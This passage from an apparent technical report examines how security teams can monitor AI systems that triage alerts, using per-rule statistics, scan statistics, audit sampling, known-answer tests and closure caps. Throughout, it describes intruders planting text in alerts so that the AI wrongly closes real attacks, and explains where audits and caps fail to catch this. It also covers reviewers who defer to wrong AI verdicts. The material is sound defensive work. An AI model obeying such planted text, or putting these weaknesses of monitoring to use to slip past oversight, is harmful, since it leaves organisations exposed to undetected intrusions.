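Suppose one rule has 20 open alerts a week, of which the AI system used to downgrade 4 and now downgrades 14. If nothing else changes, total weekly downgrades rise from 200 to 210. The total has a standard deviation of about 14 even if decisions are independent, so nobody would notice the rise. A weekly CUSUM on the total would take somewhere between 10 and 38 weeks on average to detect it, and the warning wouldn't identify the rule. The change is obvious in the rule's own count, because with a long-run downgrade rate of 20%, the chance of 14 or more downgrades among 20 alerts is about one in 540,000.

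The best evidence for monitoring groups comes from other kinds of prediction. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict people's income bracket from census data, then changed the correct answers for one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. A chi-square test on the model's overall accuracy missed 38% of these changes. Their method, which tests every subgroup above a minimum size, missed 15% and gave false alarms in 1.6% of runs without a change. The overall tests did nearly as well when the affected subgroup made up 10% or more of the data, but the example rule produces only 0.7% of open alerts.

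These figures don't apply directly to triage. The method needs correct answers to arrive over time, whereas a downgrade monitor has only the decisions. It also skips subgroups that make up less than 1% of the data, which would exclude the example rule. Even without that cut-off, ten weeks of history at 20% would give the rule a test statistic of 4.7, and the researchers report a change only above 5. But they searched up to 192,099 subgroups at once, so a SOC that watches 200 rules can use a lower threshold.

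Detection rules are a sensible place to start, but a change can follow any field in the log:

- **Model version.** If downgrades rise across many rules on the day the vendor installs a new version, the update is the likely cause.
- **Affected asset.** If they rise for one machine under several rules, a colleague may have marked it as a test machine in the inventory, or an intruder may be planting text on it.
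- **Source.** A rise confined to one sender, network address or customer points to whoever controls it.
- **Hour.** A rise at three o'clock every morning may come from a backup job, or from an attacker's scheduled script.

Splitting alerts into groups works better when the problem is concentrated in a few of them. In the ALERT-BENCH sample of Tsegai and colleagues, two rules for web-server errors produced nearly all the attack alerts and no harmless ones, so any closure under those rules was a mistake. But three attack alerts came from a rule that also produced 273 harmless ones, so closing all three would barely change that rule's closure rate.

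A change in a group's downgrade rate is a reason to read its alerts, but the cause may be harmless. Naveed and colleagues note that, in machine learning generally, a shift in a model's outputs can be detected without knowing the correct answers, but does not establish that the model is performing worse. They also found that few of the monitoring approaches they reviewed look for problems in subgroups.

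### Steadying the rates of rare groups

A list of rules sorted by downgrade rate will have the rarest rules at the top. A rule with two alerts, both downgraded, has a rate of 100%, which may be pure chance. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls hardest where there is least data:

adjusted rate = (downgrades + k × overall rate) / (alerts + k)

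This amounts to adding k imaginary alerts with the average downgrade rate to every group. In the example, the overall rate is 200 out of 2,800, or 7.1%. With k = 20, the list changes as follows:

| Rule | Downgraded this week | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 70% | 39% |
| C | 60 of 200 | 30% | 28% |

Rule B, the one that changed, now comes first. The right k depends on how much the rules' long-run rates differ. If p is the overall rate and s is the standard deviation of the rules' long-run rates, then k ≈ p(1 − p)/s² − 1. Here, an s of 5.6 percentage points gives a k of about 20. If the rules differed more, the average would predict any one rule's rate less accurately, so k should be smaller.

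Giobergia and colleagues use a simple version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every group. This pulls rates towards 50%, which is a poor guess for downgrades, and would leave rule A at the top with 75%. Their test compensates by accounting for the uncertainty in each estimate.

Shrinkage also makes real problems harder to see in groups with few alerts. Even if both of rule A's alerts were real attacks, its adjusted rate of 16% would not attract attention. When a rule has months of history, it is better to shrink its rate toward its own past rate than toward the overall rate.

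### Scan statistics

Weekly checks of single rules can miss a burst of downgrades that lasts two days or is spread thinly across several related rules. Testing every combination of rules and days separately would produce many false alarms. A scan statistic slides a window across the data, keeps the most extreme result, and compares it with a model of normal variation, as *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) describes. The whole search counts as one test, so checking many windows does not increase false alarms.

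Health departments use scan statistics to find outbreaks of disease. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version for emergency visits in New York City. With detection rules in place of neighbourhoods, it would work like this:

1. For each rule and day, calculate the expected number of downgrades: the rule's total, times the day's total, divided by all downgrades in the past 30 days.
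2. For each group of similar rules and each run of one to seven days ending today, compare the observed number c with the expected number μ. The score is (c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c), where C is the number of all downgrades.
3. Keep the window with the highest score among those with more downgrades than expected.
4. Shuffle the dates among the downgrades 999 times, repeat the search each time, and see how often chance produces a score as high.

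The researchers replayed a year of visits for diarrhoea with a threshold of one expected false alarm a year. Searching once by hospital and once by home address gave eight signals in total. The strongest was a cluster of 63 cases over two days, where 34.7 were expected, just before a citywide outbreak. They judged that at most two of the signals were false alarms. When they took a shortcut and used the count from seven days earlier as the expected number, they got at least one "significant" signal every day of the year. A SOC that only compares this week with last week risks the same result.

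The choice of groups also affects which clusters the method finds. None of the signals by home address matched a signal by hospital, so a SOC that groups alerts by rule could miss a cluster that it would find by grouping them by machine. Because the method adjusts for each day's total, it can't detect a rise that affects every group at once, so it can't replace a chart of the total. Missing data can also cause false signals. In New York, hospitals that had failed to send complete records set off several at first, and a broken log connection could do the same in a SOC.

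This method does badly on four weeks of the example. The rule has 4 downgrades in each of the first three weeks and 14 in the fourth, but the natural logarithm of its score is only 3.0. In a search over 200 rules, chance could easily produce a score that high. The method doesn't use the number of alerts each rule produced, and the 14 downgrades in the unusual week raise that week's expected number from 4 to 6.7. New York had no reliable figures for the population each hospital served, but a SOC has exact alert counts for each rule and should use them.

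A method by Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, can use it. They wrote it to find groups of people for whom a risk score is systematically too high or too low, but the calculation also works with a baseline probability of downgrade, p, for each alert:

score = the highest value, over all q, of ln(q) × downgrades − sum over alerts of ln(1 − p + q × p)

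The number q is the factor by which the odds of a downgrade have risen in the group. For the example rule, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.33, so q is 9.3 and the score is 11.7, far above the other method's 3.0.

The search covers combinations of values across several fields, such as three rules on two machines under one model version. Four fields with five values each allow about a million groups, too many to check routinely. The algorithm instead takes one field at a time, finds the best set of values for it while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the score stops rising. This may miss the highest-scoring group. To judge the result, the team runs the same search on decisions simulated from the baseline probabilities. A penalty for complicated groups makes the result easier to investigate.

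In simulations, Zhang and Neill altered 100 records and compared their scan with a standard regression method. When the altered records were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected the change about 60% of the time and the regression about 25%. The regression did better when all the altered records fell in one combination of two or three fields. *Machine Learning for Drug Overdose Surveillance* (2017) describes a similar search over records with fields such as sex and age group, which resemble the fields of an alert. None of these studies tested scan statistics on AI triage decisions.

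### Shared sources and repeated wording

Once a group stands out, a simpler check can suggest why. The team compares how often each source, account and phrase appears in the downgraded alerts and in the alerts the system left alone. To find phrases, a short program can split each text field into five-word sequences and count how many alerts contain each one.

Suppose 11 of the example rule's 14 downgraded alerts have the same phrase in the command line, and none of the other 6 alerts do. If the phrase had no connection with the downgrades, the chance of this split would be about one in 460. That figure overstates the evidence, because the program searched thousands of phrases and picked the most striking one. An analyst can still check the pattern without an exact probability by reading one of the 11 alerts, which may show that the phrase is the name of a new backup script or a sentence addressed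 to the model.

The team can count the reasons the model gives in the same way. If the notes on many downgraded alerts suddenly mention an "approved test", the team can check whether anyone approved one. Repetition alone means little because a model tends to write similar notes about similar alerts, so the team has to compare the notes with those from earlier weeks. The stated reason may also differ from what changed the decision.

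*Semantic Scan* (2016) uses scan statistics to find subtle local events in streams of text. For triage, practitioners have proposed counting repeated phrases and reasons, but this method has no published detection rates. Its main advantage is that it requires almost no resources.

### Confidence and effort

Some practitioners suggest watching for confidence values that bunch just above the closing threshold. If the system closes alerts at 0.85 or higher, planted text that pushes doubtful cases past the threshold could plausibly make closures at 0.86 or 0.88 more common. However, language models' confidence values normally bunch even without planted text. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 while answering knowledge and mathematics questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence ratings.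 GPT-5.2 most often chose 95, and two Llama models most often chose 90.

A large cluster of closures with a score of 0.9 is a concern only if the baseline has no such cluster. The team should compare the share of closures at each score with the baseline share for the same rule and model version, because a new model may produce a different score most often. That would move the cluster without necessarily changing any verdicts.

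Stated confidence may also stay high when it should fall. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, but in 80% when it answered with a number. If the team can access the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, it can monitor those too, as *SHIFT-JEV* does.

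Measures of an agent's effort have somewhat better support. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, so counting searches may not help much. The number of records returned was more informative, because wrong closures often followed searches that returned nothing. The share of closures based on no records is therefore worth charting for each rule. This share would also rise if a log source went offline, which the team would want to know anyway.

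This evidence comes from a system that nobody was attacking, so it does not show that manipulation makes empty searches more common. Practitioners have so far only proposed two other signals, shorter investigation times and fewer log events cited in the model's notes. Cited events are useful in practice because a program can check whether each one exists.

### Smaller groups and more tests

Every split leaves fewer alerts in each group. With 200 rules, the example SOC has an average of 14 open alerts per rule each week. If it also splits them by hour of the day, the average falls below one, which is too few for any test to detect much.

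Each split also adds tests. If the SOC checks 200 rules every week and wants only one false alarm a year in total, each check may give a false alarm only once in 10,400 times. The rule with 20 alerts and a normal downgrade rate of 20% then needs at least 13 downgrades in a week to trigger a warning, and its 14 exceed that by one. A rule with the same rate and five alerts a week could never trigger a warning, because all five would be downgraded by chance about once in 3,125 weeks, which is more often than the limit allows. Pooling two weeks would help, since eight downgrades among ten alerts would be enough, but the warning could then come a week later.

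A slow rise in downgrades within a small group is even harder to detect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends tests that can find a change in one group of patients while overall performance holds steady, with the minimum group size set in advance based on clinicians' needs. It still lists gradual decline within specific groups, where data is limited, as an open problem.

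## The case for re-checking a sample of closed alerts

Charts and scans can show that an AI system's decisions have changed, but not whether the decisions are wrong. And if the system began closing alerts about five real attacks a day, the extra closures would be too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in the daily count. Supporters of re-checking conclude that someone has to investigate closed alerts again. Doing this for all 1,600 closures a day would cancel the benefit of automation, so they propose re-checking a sample.

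Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, argues for re-checking a sample of closed alerts, writing from inside InfoGuard, a Swiss company that runs a SOC for its customers. Analysts who check every AI analysis do the work twice, which Bortoluzzi calls a "trust tax", while those who have seen the AI get a hundred cases right tend to accept the next one without checking it. Neither group knows how often the AI is wrong. Factories solved a similar problem long ago by testing a random sample of screws and judging the whole shipment by the result.

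An audit sample is a random set of closed alerts that reviewers re-examine independently. A program can draw the sample, which keeps analysts from picking cases that look interesting or easy. Independent review is harder, because the reviewer has to reach a verdict from the evidence without relying on the AI's answer.

### How soon a sample contains a wrong closure

Suppose the example system wrongly closes 5 attacks among its 1,600 daily closures, and analysts audit 50 closures a day. If r is the share of closures that are wrong and n is the size of the sample, then:

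chance of at least one wrong closure in the sample = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Here r is 5/1,600, or 0.31%, and the team has about a 14% chance each day of drawing a wrongly closed attack. On average, it draws the first one after about 7 days, and by then the system has closed about 35. The chance that the sample contains no attacks for two weeks is one in nine.

Finding an attack sooner requires a much larger sample. To have a 50% chance of including an attack in the first day's sample, analysts would have to audit about 207 closures. A 95% chance would require about 720, nearly half the total. If a careful audit takes ten minutes, even 50 would fill one analyst's working day.

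The chance of catching any particular attack depends on the fraction of closures the team audits. If the team audits 50 of 1,600 closures, each wrong closure has a 97% chance of going unreviewed, so an intruder who needs only one alert closed will almost certainly get past the audit. The audit is mainly useful for estimating how often the system errs. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of closures audited, not the fraction, so 50 audits give nearly as good an estimate for 16,000 closures as for 1,600.

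### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose analysts audit 300 closures over six days and find no mistakes. The error rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives a limit on how high it could plausibly be. It asks which error rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean sample:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 300 clean audits, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 1,600 closures is 16 a day, about three times the number of missed attacks in the example. Lowering the limit to 5 a day would take 960 clean audits, or 19 days' work. If the system makes 5 such mistakes a day, there is only a 5% chance that 960 audits would find none of them.

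The limit also describes an average over the whole period. If the mistakes began yesterday, nearly all of the 960 audits are of alerts closed before then.

Finding a few errors also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If auditors find 3 wrongly closed attacks in 1,000 audits, the estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06% to 0.87%. That interval corresponds to between 1 and 14 wrongly closed attacks a day, which is too wide to confirm that the number has doubled from 5 to 10.

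### Auditing risky closures more often

A team can improve its chances of finding mistakes by looking where they are more likely or more harmful. In stratified sampling, the team divides the closures into groups (strata) and draws a separate random sample from each. One group might contain closures on important servers and closures based on searches that returned no results. Many of the mistakes that Tsegai and colleagues found involved such searches.

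Suppose this risky group contains 100 of the day's 1,600 closures and 4 of the 5 missed attacks. If the team splits its 50 audits evenly between the risky group and the other 1,500 closures, the daily chance of drawing at least one attack rises from 14% to about 70%. If all five attacks are instead among the other 1,500 closures, the chance falls to 8%.

The share of mistakes in such a sample overstates the error rate for all closures, because risky closures make up half the audits but only a sixteenth of all closures. Weighting each audited closure by the number of closures it represents corrects for this. The table shows invented results for 20 days.

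| Group | Closures | Audited | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 30,000 | 500 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

The unweighted error rate is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. The weighted estimate is 140 attacks among 32,000 closures, or 0.44%. The true figure in this example is 100 attacks, or 0.31%. The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true figure on average over many repeated draws, but a single draw can be well off. The one attack from the ordinary group contributes 60 of the 140, so the estimate would have been 80 without it.

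Risk-weighted sampling extends this to individual alerts. A program gives each closure its own chance of selection, perhaps 1 in 5 for a closure on a payroll server and 1 in 100 for a routine login. The closure's weight is one divided by that chance. The program must log the chance when it draws the sample. Every closure needs some chance of selection, because weights can't make up for a group that nobody audits. If the team reads every closure under a suspicious rule, those closures get a weight of 1.

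### How SOCs sample today

Several companies have adopted ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. The inspector chooses a tolerable level of defects, and the standard's tables give the sample size and the number of defects at which the batch fails. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI system for investigating alerts, applies the standard to the system's output. Bortoluzzi sorts errors into three classes, with the lowest tolerance for those that could cause real harm, such as missing a severe incident, and higher tolerances for poor explanations and procedural slips. InfoGuard's software selects cases at random every week, with larger quotas for critical ones, and analysts review them using a mandatory checklist. Bortoluzzi gives no error rates from this process.

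Expel, another company that runs security operations for its customers, describes its sampling in *How to measure SOC quality*. It handled about 500 alerts a day and reviewed 20, with a limit of four defects. If the limit applies to the sample, a day on which analysts mishandled 10% of alerts would pass the check about 96% of the time.

Batch inspection works best for fairly common faults, and missed attacks are rare. In the example SOC, 20 audits a day would include one of the five attacks on only 6% of days. Even if the team audited 50 alerts a day and failed the batch for a single missed attack, about 85% of batches would pass. The standard also lets a team inspect less after a run of good results. That saves work, but cutting the daily sample from 50 to 20 would lengthen the average wait to find the first attack from 7 days to about 16.

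Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that analysts at Intezer, another vendor, evaluate a random 5% of all alerts. At that rate, analysts in the example would check 80 closures a day, and the average wait would be 4.4 days.

The most detailed public procedure, *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, recommends daily random spot checks of alerts that the AI closed or escalated, a weekly review of particular alert types, and a full review after any significant incident involving the AI. For each mistake, the analyst records the correct outcome, the reason for overruling the AI, and any context the AI lacked. The SOC then tracks how often reviewers reverse automatic closures. The guidelines don't specify a sample size, so a team that adopts them still has to work out what its spot checks can detect. The team should also calculate the reversal rate from the random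 checks alone, because the weekly reviews target likely problems.

### Below-the-line testing at banks

Banks have long sampled activity they would not normally investigate. Their software raises an alert when a transaction or pattern of transactions exceeds a threshold, and investigators check it for signs of money laundering. In below-the-line testing, the bank examines activity just under the threshold. If much of it is suspicious, the threshold is too high. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), recommends that institutions with large transaction volumes consider testing both above and below the line, which it describes as raising and lowering thresholds in a test environment and measuring the results.

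The method worked at U.S. Bank, but managers ignored the results. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a ruling by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency, describes how the bank ran 22 queries to find suspicious transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. From 2007, investigators reviewed samples of transactions from just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report to the government.

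Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank, which had about 30 investigators for this work, instead stopped the tests in April 2012. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had failed to report over $318 million in suspicious activity because of suppressed alerts. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for these and other violations. A SOC could avoid the temptation to stop testing by deciding before an audit what error rate will make it restrict automatic closures, and who has the authority to do so.

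In an AI triage system, the closest equivalent to the line is the confidence threshold for closing an alert. If the system closes alerts at 0.85 or higher, analysts could check a sample of closures between 0.85 and 0.90 to see whether the threshold is too low. The error rate in that band wouldn't apply to other closures, just as U.S. Bank's 50% didn't apply to every transaction without an alert. The band may also be nearly empty, because language models tend to give the same few confidence values. A SOC would still need a random sample of all closures, because planted text could mislead the model into wrongly closing an alert at 0.95, well above the threshold.

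### Known-answer alerts in the live queue

Nearly all the alerts in a random audit are harmless, because only one closure in 320 in the example is an attack. A team can learn more from each check by simulating attacks to create known-answer alerts, which are test alerts whose correct decision the team knows in advance. For example, a staff member might run a harmless copy of an attacker's script on a spare laptop, so that the usual detector fires and the alert joins the live queue. Nothing the model reads should identify the alert as a test.

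Suppose the team inserts ten fresh attacks a day, and the AI system normally closes one of them. If the decisions are independent, it will close five or more by chance about once in 610 days, so the team can set a warning at five and stay within the limit of one false alarm a year. If a bad update makes the system close half of all attacks, it will reach five on 62% of days, and the team will get a warning after 1.6 days on average. The 50 audited closures contain an average of only 0.16 attacks a day.

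These tests cover only attacks the team thought of. They can also miss manipulation aimed at particular alerts. If an intruder plants text in the command lines on one compromised server, a test on a spare laptop won't contain that text, and the system may handle the test correctly. Tests also add to analysts' work, unless the workflow removes them from the queue once the AI has made its decision. Analysts who regularly see tests may start to assume that any strange alert is a test.

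### Replaying a fixed set

A SOC can also store a few hundred past alerts with verified answers and run them through the AI system every day, outside the live queue. Most of the ordinary variation in closures disappears because the alerts stay the same. If 190 of 200 stored alerts always get the same verdict and the model closes each of the other 10, which are borderline, half the time, the number of closures has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6. The standard deviation for 200 new alerts, each with an 80% chance of closure, would be about 5.7. A change of 5 closures is therefore a clear warning on the stored set, even though it would be unremarkable among new alerts.

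Comparing the fixed set with the live closure rate helps the team find the cause of a change:

| Fixed set | Live closure rate | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model, the prompt or their settings |
| Unchanged | Changed | The incoming alerts, including any planted text |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model or prompt, with effects that cancel out or touch few live alerts |
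| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a change, though a few live alerts may still be affected |

Replaying stored alerts only works if the model gets the same information each time. Because Elastic's agents also read recent case outcomes, a stored alert could get a different verdict next month even if the model and prompt haven't changed. The team therefore has to store the case history and search results with each alert. But a replay with stored history can't detect a fault in the live history, such as a build-up of wrong closures. Running the set again with current history would reveal that. The team must also keep replayed verdicts out of the case records, or the agents may find them when the same alerts are replayed later.

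A fixed set of alerts won't contain new kinds of attack or text that an intruder planted recently. It can include old injection attempts, which would show whether an update has made the model easier to fool. The set goes out of date as the company's software and detection rules change, but if the team replaces many alerts at once, it can no longer compare the results with those from earlier days. To keep the comparison, the team can run the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks.

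### Reviewers who defer to the AI

An audit finds only the mistakes its reviewers recognise, and reviewers may wrongly agree with the AI because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

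Elastic's comparison of AI verdicts with analysts' closure reasons is vulnerable to this bias, because analysts can see the verdict before they pick a reason. When agreement was around 60%, analysts had stopped reading the summaries, so the AI probably had little influence on their decisions. Once the summaries improved, analysts began to check them and close cases right away. Some of the rise in agreement to 92% may therefore have come from analysts deferring to the AI more, and it's impossible to tell from the published figures how much came from that and how much from better verdicts. One agent is also instructed to treat the analyst's chosen reason as the truth about a past case, so a carelessly chosen reason can influence later verdicts.

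Microsoft has measured the effect in a randomised trial. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 outside security analysts to judge 25 emails each. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as possible phishing, in which a sender tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The analysts fell into three groups at random:

- **Control (52 people).** They saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
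- **Aware (56 people).** They saw the AI agent's verdict and its reasons, with the emails it considered malicious first.
- **Blind (59 people).** They had the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by changing its verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious" and attaching a plausible reason to each. Each analyst's queue contained one of these ten emails. In the control group, which saw no verdicts, 17% of analysts missed it, compared with 46% in the aware group.

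With one such email per analyst, those percentages correspond to about 9 misses among 52 people and 26 among 56. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 5, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails. The aware group reached the mislabelled attack after all the emails marked malicious, when they may have expected only harmless ones. The blind group's miss rate on these attacks could have settled this, but Bono doesn't report it.

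The aware group also had good reason to trust the agent, because they had been told that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent's "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on people's judgments. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the aware group and 48% of the control group made the same mistake, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent considers safe, since they mostly agree with it. That follows for analysts who can see the agent's verdict, but the control group, who could not, caught 83% of the same attacks. This supports hiding the verdict from reviewers. If reviewers in the example SOC missed attacks at the trial's rates, they would recognise a wrong closure after an average of about 8 days with the verdict hidden and 12 days with it shown.

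### Hiding the verdict

Supporters of audits propose that reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance on AI. It also found that explanations can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. Reviewers can read the AI's reasoning after recording a verdict, in case it mentions evidence they missed.

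To hide the AI's verdict in a system like Elastic's, the team would need to give reviewers a separate view of each alert without the AI's note, tags and close reason. Reviewers would still know that the AI considered every alert harmless if the audit contained only closures. The team can prevent this by mixing in alerts that the AI escalated and alerts from known attacks.

Reviewers who can't see the verdict also raise more false alarms. In Bono's trial, the control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the aware group. At those rates, auditing 50 closures a day would produce about 17 disputes with the verdict hidden and 7 with it shown, nearly all of them reviewer mistakes. A SOC with more evidence available should do better. The trial also encouraged analysts to flag doubtful cases, because it paid them partly for speed and gave four points for spotting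 a malicious email but only one for clearing a harmless one. Even so, a second person should settle each dispute before it counts as an AI error.

There is also evidence that AI help makes analysts better at everyday investigations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) compared analysts with and without Dropzone AI's product in simulated scenarios. Analysts with the product were 22–29% more accurate and finished 45–61% faster. The study covers one vendor's product and measures overall performance, not how often analysts caught the AI's mistakes. A SOC can keep the benefit by showing analysts the AI's output in daily work and hiding it only during the audit.

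The team can also use the known attacks in the audit queue to measure how often reviewers recognise an attack. Suppose reviewers recognise 24 of 40 planted attacks, or 60%, and find 3 wrong closures in 1,000 audits. Dividing by 0.6 corrects the estimate to 5 in 1,000. The same correction applies to the rule of three, so the upper limit after 300 clean audits is 1.7% instead of 1%. This assumes that planted attacks are about as hard to recognise as real ones, which the team can't verify directly.

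Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* proposes having AI tools check all the work against set criteria, which would make sampling unnecessary. That would remove the long wait for a bad closure to turn up, but the checker may miss the same attacks as the triage system. All five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If each had missed alerts independently at its own rate, all five would have missed between 4 and 22 of the same alerts.

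AIDA used the same underlying model and escalated 23 of those 26. It retrieved at least one record before every final decision on an attack alert, although some of its searches found nothing. A second AI may therefore be a useful reviewer if it investigates differently from the first. It would still read any text an intruder had planted in the alert, and that text could fool it too.

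## The case for limiting in advance what the AI may close

Control charts and audits both examine alerts that the AI system has already closed. In the example SOC, analysts who audit 50 closures a day take about a week to sample the first wrongly closed attack, which gives the intruder that week to work. Supporters of advance limits therefore want fixed rules on which alerts the model may close. Such a rule might send every alert about a payroll server to a person, whatever the model's verdict.

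Prompt injection is one of the main reasons given for limiting in advance what the AI may close. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Training and filtering make this less likely but don't rule it out, so David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that restricts what the system can do.

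The principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is stricter. Once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Taken literally, this would stop the model from closing almost any alert, because most alerts contain text that an outsider may have written.

Official advice is looser. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for AI agents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the guidance also calls for a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high". In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and then expand. A SOC following this advice would decide which kinds of alert it could tolerate the model closing wrongly, and let the model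 close only those.

### Fixed queries and risk limits

The simplest limit is a fast path that sends rare and severe alerts to analysts instead of the model. Fixed queries can also close simple false positives without the model. Elastic's engineers tag each detection rule when they write it, and the tag determines which queries may close its alerts. One query closes an alert if the same network address had a low-risk login in the previous 24 hours.

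An intruder can meet a query's conditions, even though planted text can't manipulate the query. For example, someone working through an employee's infected laptop has the employee's network address, so the login check could close the alert before any model or person reads it.

Between these extremes, a risk limit bars the model from closing alerts above a certain score. In the system described by Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, detectors produce the score. Each suspicious signal about a person, device or program has a weight w between 0 and 1, which is smaller if the detector fires often:

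new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Three signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the risk from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and a fourth raises it to 0.94. The risk halves every six hours. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst, and the model may close the others only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

The confidence condition is the weaker of the two because the model supplies its own confidence score. Canale measured the accuracy of these scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Some small models that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence condition never stopped them.

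### Letting the model answer "uncertain"

A model that must choose between "threat" and "harmless" may choose "harmless" when it has found too little evidence. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a system with a third verdict, "uncertain", which leaves the alert for a person. The system chose searches to run on a web server's logs, summarised the results, and then gave a verdict or asked for one more round of searches.

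The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on half an hour of logs from an attack and 100 times on half an hour of logs without one. The table shows how many runs ended in each verdict.

| Model | Attack: malicious / benign / uncertain | No attack: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
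| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

If only a "benign" verdict closed an alert, the system would have wrongly closed 7 of the 400 attack runs. The number of alerts left for people varies widely between models. GPT-5-mini made no wrong closures, but only because it closed nothing. If all 2,000 of the example's daily alerts were harmless and the same percentages applied, people would receive about 220 with Claude 3 Haiku, 960 with Gemma and all 2,000 with GPT-5-mini. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than reducing uncertain ones, since a good model still clears part of the queue.

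The option to answer "uncertain" only helps if the model uses it. In a comparison without the log searches, the models had little more than counts of events and an alert reading "Suspicious behaviour". Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 99 of the 100 attack runs, which was the right response to so little evidence, while Gemma answered "benign" every time. The study used one attack scenario, built around repeated password guessing, and replayed the same logs in every run. The results therefore show how consistent each model was on that case, but are weak evidence about other attacks.

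### A cap on closures per rule

A closure cap limits how many alerts from one detection rule the system may close in an hour. Once the system reaches the cap, further alerts from that rule go to people. Unlike a rate monitor that only sends a warning, the cap stops further closures without waiting for someone to read it.

Suppose the example SOC's 1,600 daily closures are spread evenly over 200 rules, or eight a day for each rule. If closures occur independently, some rule would exceed five closures in an hour by chance two or three times a year, but would exceed six only about once in eight years. A cap of six closures per rule per hour therefore stays within the tolerance of one false alarm a year. If planted text then appears in 100 alerts from one rule within an hour, the system can close six of them and must pass on the other 94.

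A cap of six closures an hour still allows 144 a day from a rule that normally has eight. A second cap of 22 a day would prevent most of that excess, and a rule would exceed it by chance slightly less than once a year. Neither cap stops an intruder who needs only one alert closed. Real alerts arrive in clusters, so both caps would take effect more often than estimated here, and busier rules would need higher caps.

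A cap on the AI's closures also makes false alarms more work to handle. If a software update makes one rule produce 500 extra harmless alerts, a chart gives a warning that someone can resolve in minutes, while a cap sends nearly all 500 to analysts who normally receive 400 a day. The excess alerts do still reach someone, whereas U.S. Bank's limits on alert numbers kept suspicious transactions from investigators.

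### Canale's test in a simulated company

The most detailed test of advance limits is a November 2026 preprint by Canale, its sole author, who also wrote the design it tests. The main results come from simulated data.

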